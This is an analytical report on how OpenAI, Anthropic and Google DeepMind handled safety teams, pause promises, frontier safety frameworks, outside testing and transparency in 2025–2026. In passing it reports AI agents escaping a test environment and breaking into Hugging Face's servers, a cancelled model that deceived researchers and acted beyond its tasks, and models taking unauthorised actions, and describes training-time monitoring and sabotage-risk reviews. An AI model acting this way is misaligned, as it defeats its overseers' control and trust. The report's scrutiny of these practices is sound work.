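On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The three denied this in an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

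Korbak said OpenAI had told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after some of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

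On October 9, OpenAI called the conduct of three safety researchers it had fired a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because researchers might break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. Losing three people hardly changes OpenAI's safety headcount, but it could have a greater effect if their colleagues now tell outside evaluators less. SB 53's protection for safety staff probably does not cover ordinary conversations with METR, a private organisation.

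### Where safety spending grew

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It had previously concentrated on the riskiest work, but the monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all testing in which the more capable models use tools. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI systems that investigate further. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the training or testing if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

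OpenAI's safety monitoring takes a lot of computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) in the monitored work. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge of 2023. The overhead would equal 5% of OpenAI's total computing if the monitored work made up a quarter of that total, but only 0.4% if it made up 2%. OpenAI did not disclose the share, but said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

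OpenAI and Anthropic were also hiring safety staff in 2026. In July, OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, and Anthropic was recruiting safety analysts, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). In a later advertisement, OpenAI sought researchers to make AI agents safer and was willing to take people with no background in safety. This suggests it wanted to enlarge the pool of specialists as well as compete for existing ones.

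OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute for independent research on making AI systems behave as intended. That would pay about 20 researchers for a year at the midpoint of the base salary range OpenAI advertised in July, or considerably more at university salaries.

The wider field has grown too. McAleese estimates that the number of people doing technical AI safety research full-time rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical safety staff rose from 100 to 500. These totals include staff at charities and other organisations, so they do not measure growth at developers alone.

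### Did weaker regulation close the teams?

None of the closures came during the months of light regulatory pressure between January and August 2025, when most should have come if weaker regulation had caused them.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Creates Superalignment and pledges 20% of computing | Rising: White House commitments that month |
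| May 2024 | Closes Superalignment, creates a board committee | Rising: Seoul commitments that month |
| September 2024 | Creates Mission Alignment | Uncertain: California's SB 1047 awaits a decision |
| October 2024 | Closes AGI Readiness | Lower in California after the veto of SB 1047, unchanged in Washington |
| Early 2026 | Closes Mission Alignment | Mixed: SB 53 in force, Washington opposed to state laws |
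| July 2026 | Merges safety with research, reportedly splits up Preparedness | Rising after the June testing order |
| August 2026 | Expands monitoring | Rising: federal testing framework agreed |

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team only weeks after the veto of SB 1047, so a lower expectation of strict rules may have contributed. But the bill required audits and incident reports, which were not the team's work. The job advertisements also suggest that causes differed by company. The federal government withdrew its demands on both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet in 2025 safety openings appeared to fall at OpenAI and rise at Google DeepMind.

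Conflict among OpenAI's leaders explains Superalignment's end better. In November 2023, Sutskever, then a director, voted to remove Altman, who soon returned. Five people told Kahn that the team had more trouble getting chips after that. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget, and he never returned to work at the company. So while government pressure was still rising, Superalignment lost the kind of inside defender who kept programmes alive in Kelly and Dobbin's history of affirmative action. Another of Kahn's sources said that the team had been short of chips from the start, so the conflict probably worsened an existing problem.

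Commercial pressure could explain that earlier shortage, since chips used for safety research can't also train a product or serve customers. The pressure was probably strong in 2026 too, when OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI cut other work as well as safety. Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests", and the company closed its video app, Sora. Some former staff directly blame commercial motives, though Leike left after a dispute and Balesni was defending himself. But OpenAI was already competing hard when it made the 20% pledge, and it accepted costly delays to its research in August 2026. Commercial pressure therefore explains the general shortage of resources better than it explains when any one closure happened.

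OpenAI's explanation that it was reorganising routinely is most convincing for Mission Alignment, a team of seven whose leader received a new title. The company was also replacing executives in other areas, including its chief revenue officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The explanation is less convincing for Superalignment, given the refusal to provide chips and the resignations.

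These closures do not fit the prediction that standing structures mostly survive, at least in name. Unlike a bank's risk committee, an AI safety team is not named in any law, so OpenAI gains little by keeping one intact. Reorganising a team is also easy to undo if the staff remain at the company, but hard to undo when half the specialists leave.

Whether safety work survives seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the team's name. Superalignment studied systems that did not yet exist, and AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment dealt largely with AI's effects on society. Such work mostly benefits people outside the company. OpenAI has expanded monitoring and agent safety, which also protect it from another break-in by its own models. In the decision rule, this work has a higher private value, and the Hugging Face incident probably raised it further. This pattern is based on a handful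 of teams at one company, and the grant to The Alignment Project does not fit it well, since other developers can use the results for free.

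## AI developers' promises to pause or hold back

Until a dangerous model exists, promising to stop training one costs a developer much less than paying a safety team every month. Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

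### From threshold to pause

A conditional promise in a framework links a capability threshold to a required safeguard, and states what happens if the safeguard is missing. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make one. The safeguards would be filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). If tests can't rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to withhold the model or stop training it.

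Anthropic's safety policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost, and says the policy pushed it to build better filters. A conditional promise can therefore lead a developer to spend on safeguards before it has to pause development.

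That same month, Anthropic also made its level 3 security standard slightly easier to meet, just as the standard was about to apply. The standard had excused the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excused it from stopping sophisticated insiders of any kind, and any insider compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

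### Old and new wording

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since publishing them.

| Developer | Early promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | February 2026: to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: not to release a model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards, or develop one further if it remains "critical" | April 2025: to require safeguards, but possibly adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
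| Google DeepMind | 2024: to put a model on hold or take other precautions if safeguards are not ready | April 2026: to have an internal body approve the safety case before a broad release |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the 2023 promise as a public commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that keep the risks acceptable. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. The February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes much further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

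OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. Before relaxing a requirement, it promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions narrow the clause, though OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared.

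The 2025 version of OpenAI's voluntary framework also made it optional to test whether a model can spread disinformation, according to Fortune. A later companion document on how OpenAI meets specific legal obligations covers "harmful manipulation". The two risks overlap, so the law seems to have led OpenAI to bring back part of what it had stopped requiring.

Google DeepMind has strengthened its framework in some ways. The company says it published versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest raises the required level of security and adds measures against insiders, a group that Anthropic had partly excluded a year earlier. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. ConductAtlas,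 a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Google DeepMind considers its security measures fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

Google's company-wide AI principles changed more abruptly. Since 2018 Google had listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on February 4, 2025, the same day that Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework. In a blog post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

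That pledge was unconditional. It ruled out some military and surveillance work, so the developer gave up more potential revenue as governments sought to buy more AI. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI two weeks before the developer dropped the pledge, but the order had never required it. Demand from defence customers is a more likely reason for the change than relief from regulation.

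### Why Anthropic ended its pause promise

Anthropic's first reason was that nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

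In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would be coordinating safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It later wrote that the political climate had instead become "anti-regulatory". Some of those safeguards might be impossible without government help. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need assistance from national security agencies.

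Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to rewrite the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

The new policy also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

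Whether a pause by one AI developer reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how its rivals react. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, or about 6% together. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4%. But if the other two hurry to win its customers and their risk rises to 3.5% each, the total rises to about 7%. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on something like the second case. The company acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was relying on a forecast.

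Every developer can also make this argument. In the first case, each of the three developers could decide that removing 2 percentage points of risk was not worth losing its place in the market, and the total risk would stay at 6%. Anthropic responds that governments or other outside bodies should oversee all developers, which would solve the problem if it happened.

### What replaced the promise

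Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018–2024 rate.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. According to Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), this will seldom apply because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

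In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good. If that evidence were missing for even one of these competitors, the promise to delay would not apply. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with few resources, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

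The rest of the policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic promises regular reports on risk and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It has met several of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on ambitious new kinds of security. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goals are useful safety investments, but Anthropic chose them because it thought they were achievable, and none of these required it to hold back a product.

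Critics replied that reports and goals inform the public about a danger but don't oblige Anthropic to stop. The old promise did, at least in principle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, and the decision is left entirely to Anthropic's managers.

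The critics have the better argument about how far the policy binds the company, but the old promise might not have held anyway. A company that believed a required safeguard was impossible would probably have rewritten the promise, perhaps in a greater hurry. By rewriting it openly, Anthropic at least warned customers, staff and officials that they could not rely on a pause.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

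A developer can also narrow a promise by interpreting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

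OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified this in the model's safety report, which stated that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently on long tasks.

OpenAI's interpretation is defensible, because a model that can find security flaws but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to cause serious trouble by itself. But OpenAI clarified the promise when it released the model to which the promise would have applied, so people could suspect it of choosing the interpretation that allowed the release. Settling the meaning a year earlier would have avoided that suspicion.

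The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks and bans misleading statements about compliance. But a promise is hard to enforce when the developer that wrote it calls it ambiguous, so vague wording gives developers some legal protection.

### Holding back without a promise

Developers held back several models in 2026, and in the best-known cases no public promise clearly required them to. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but it has no separate threshold for hacking.

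The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though any practical gain in finding them was less certain.

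In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks it was given.

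OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so cancelling it must have lost the company some business. The loss was limited because OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, launched only weeks before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have had reason to avoid an agent that opened applications without permission. The cancellation was therefore partly ordinary quality control, which a firm has reason to keep up whatever the government does.

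Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some internal work for safety reasons. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

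Anthropic's largest discretionary delay came in November 2026, when the company postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model, according to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

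A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Yet its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption may have contributed, but nothing in the rise suggests that investors expected the delay to do the company much harm. If caution also reassures customers, staff and officials, a short pause may be worth more to the company than the lost time and reassigned staff suggest.

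Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up, because they can't see how it uses its chips. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement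 from extremely dangerous capabilities, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 12 weeks in total. The 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants a law to impose would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, covers how the company's models should behave after release. It would require them to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft is therefore little evidence of whether Microsoft would give up revenue by holding a model back.

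Developers do hold back at their own discretion, usually for weeks or a few months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this significantly hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not. A binding promise would matter most in the cases where it does not.

### Politics, rivalry or the approaching trigger?

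Several promises weakened between January and August 2025, when federal pressure was light. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February, OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May. The timing of these changes fits a political explanation better than the timing of the closures of OpenAI's safety teams did. But the changes did not all go in one direction. Anthropic also added a threshold for biological and other weapons in March, and Google DeepMind published another version of its framework in September.

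Politics explains the end of Anthropic's pause promise less directly. Anthropic withdrew the promise 13 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. By then, SB 53 and the EU's duties were in force, so the company was under more binding law than before. But it had become less confident that governments would soon restrain its competitors. SB 53 did not prevent the withdrawal, because it lets developers weaken their own frameworks.

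Anthropic emphasised competition as its reason, and competition clearly shaped the new wording, as it had shaped OpenAI's. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Competition had intensified since then, which could explain some of the change, but not why it happened in February 2026.

The timing best fits the explanation that the trigger was getting close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed the existing threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published the rewritten policy two weeks later. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The developer withdrew its promise when the trigger was close but had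 not been met, as in the invented example of a conditional promise.

The three causes probably worked together. The trigger was close enough to make a costly pause likely, competition raised the cost, and without a law binding all developers, Anthropic alone would have borne it. If Congress had imposed the same duty on every large developer in 2025, the trigger would have been just as close, but Anthropic would have had much less reason to withdraw its promise.

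In November Anthropic met its threshold and delayed its next model. This partly contradicts the decision rule, which gives a developer little reason to pause at great expense when no law requires it. But the delay was short, its expense was uncertain, and the company did not say it delayed the model because it had crossed the threshold.

Government pressure was also rising by then. Voters had just elected a Congress whose Democratic leaders wanted to regulate AI, and Anthropic was asking that Congress to pass a law. A visible six-week delay made its request more credible, and would end at about the time the new members took their seats. The restriction on Mythos is better evidence of restraint under light pressure, because it came in April, before the federal government had turned back towards testing.

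## Safety testing and public reporting by AI developers

AI developers repeat some safety practices with every new model, such as publishing a system card or letting outsiders test it. If the decision rule is right, developers should cut back on these practices soon after regulatory pressure falls. Hardly any law required the practices before August 2025. The table shows when that changed for the largest developers.

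| Practice | Compulsory from | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | January 2026 (California) | Most of its contents |
| Publishing a safety report with each new model | January 2026 (California) | Most detail beyond a summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside testing before release | No general duty, though the EU's voluntary code expects it, with exceptions | In the US, whether to allow it at all |
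| Reporting serious incidents to officials | August 2025 (EU), January 2026 (California) | Telling the public |
| Sharing risk information with government | October 2023 to January 2025 (federal), January 2026 (California) | Letting federal officials test a model |

From those dates on, a developer that keeps up a practice may simply be obeying the law.

### Frameworks spread during the loosening

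METR's first comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025, a month before California began requiring such frameworks, METR counted twelve. Twenty companies had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments, so at least eight had not done so.

The number therefore grew while the US government was withdrawing its demands. This is weak evidence against the decision rule's prediction, because the companies had made their promise before the withdrawal and knew that the EU's rules were coming.

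Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover protecting a model's weights from theft, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight describe when the company would halt development. Seven commit the developer to testing for a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a developer could use weak prompts, stop early and conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

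Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered these from what each company had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

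The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, with 4. The average is slightly high because eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for promising to label AI-made audio and images. Without those points, it would be 50%.

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this promise as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Three companies met two of the three requirements and none met all three, so the other two companies with points could have raised the total to at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%. If they met one requirement each, the total is 8 points, or 17%.

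The score measures public evidence, so a company with good security could still score zero if it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that had tested its models for years before July 2023 got the same point as one that started because of the White House. To measure change, the researchers would have needed the same scores from early 2023. They also stopped collecting evidence 20 days before President Trump revoked Biden's order, so their results don't cover how companies responded to the revocation.

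The revocation did not cancel the voluntary commitments, but in early 2025 Anthropic removed a list of its Biden-era commitments from its website. After a watchdog group noticed, the company said that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The deletion suggests that Anthropic saw less benefit in advertising a link to the previous administration. It is poor evidence that the company had stopped doing the work, because removing a web page saves almost nothing.

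The companies also said they intended to keep their promises only until regulations on the same issues came into force. A signatory could now argue that California's law has replaced its promise to publish safety reports, even though the law may require less.

### System cards that came late

Several developers published system cards late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

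All of this happened between January and August 2025, when regulatory pressure was light, as the decision rule would predict. But the federal government had never required system cards, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed no penalty for skipping one. Competition is a more direct explanation, because a developer can release a model sooner if it writes the card afterwards. Developers may also have worried less about how this looked because a strict federal law had become less likely.

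A late model card is still somewhat useful to researchers, but customers will have used the model for weeks before they can read about its risks. Google and xAI published their cards late, so they are examples of scaling back. OpenAI did not publish a card for one model but kept publishing them for others.

Since January 2026, large developers that repeat these gaps risk a fine in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to publish cards. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, included a summary by an outside evaluator. California requires little more than a summary, so the depth of the cards is now better evidence of voluntary effort than their existence.

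### The fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks developers' scores over time, which the study of the White House promises does not. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched for it |
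| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six |

Researchers' methods explain much of the apparent rise in companies' transparency under the Biden administration and the apparent decline under Trump.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that when researchers asked companies to fill in a report in 2024, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from companies responding to that request.

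For 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions for the first time and made several harder. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, none of which scored above 32. Without them the average score would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 58. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

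The harder questions can't fully explain the lower scores, because IBM and Writer raised theirs significantly on the same questions. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while OpenAI lost 14 points and Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 each. Mistral's fall may be partly due to its not submitting a report in 2025, but Meta did submit one.

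The clearest sign of real secrecy is when a company stops answering a question it once answered. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but disclosed none of these in 2025. Wan and colleagues mention other such cases but don't base a separate score on them. Averaging only the questions that stayed the same, for only the companies in both editions, would give a much better measure of how far disclosure fell.

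Even a genuine fall in the Index would not necessarily mean less safety reporting. About a quarter of the 2025 questions deal with risks, protections, monitoring after release or accountability. Many of the others cover topics such as the source of training data and data centres' water use. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They usually published tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them.

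The researchers finalized the scores before October 2025, so California's law had not yet taken effect. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. That may be an early effect of the EU's rules, or more open companies may have been more likely to sign. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. The wide gap between IBM and its rivals supports this, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know more about what they are buying.

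### More outside testing, on the companies' terms

Outside testing grew, although it was voluntary for US developers. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. By 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, had agreements with five developers. The increase may have had more to do with the US government's renewed interest in testing after April 2026 than with the companies' own wishes.

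Developers have also given METR, a non-profit evaluator, more access. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary, four of these companies let METR test models they were using internally in 2026, read the models' written reasoning and see unpublished evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the company.

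Anthropic has let METR criticise it in public. In an initial pilot in October 2025, METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and it published the result in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR found the evidence in a later sabotage report generally clear (METR, 2026). Two months later, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic continued the arrangement after this criticism and let METR's staff work inside the company that August.

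How much say the companies had over what METR published varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | Access | Company control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and unpublished evidence at four companies | Companies decided which unpublished evidence to release but could not edit the report |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, plus company data | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
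| Study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks at the company | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |

The September test relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own, so the exercise was closer to a review of the company's evidence than to an independent experiment. Such a review can catch a weak argument but might miss a problem that the company also missed.

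Short tests like this one cost a developer little. METR did the work unpaid, and ten business days of testing need not delay a release if the developer's own final checks take as long, in which case the cost of delay, D, in the decision rule is close to zero. The developer also gets a safety claim that customers and officials are more likely to believe. That helps explain why outside testing survived a period in which some developers published system cards late. Developers would have more reason to drop a test that delayed every release by three months.

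#### What Anthropic removed from METR's study

In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

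Readers have to take much of this reporting on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

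Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. If the evidence showed which research methods worked best, publishing it could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost anything embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether that happened here.

The missing evidence matters more because the published figures are uncertain. METR's main measure of progress showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model depends on a doubling of progress, so it matters in practice whether the true figure is closer to 1.4 or 2.

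Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. No major developer publishes this split, which would have shown more about safety investment than any system card does. Anthropic could have had an innocent reason, since some work serves both purposes and is hard to classify. But it was free to drop the check, whereas a bank can't cancel part of a regulator's examination.

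METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

#### The August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up and it called a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

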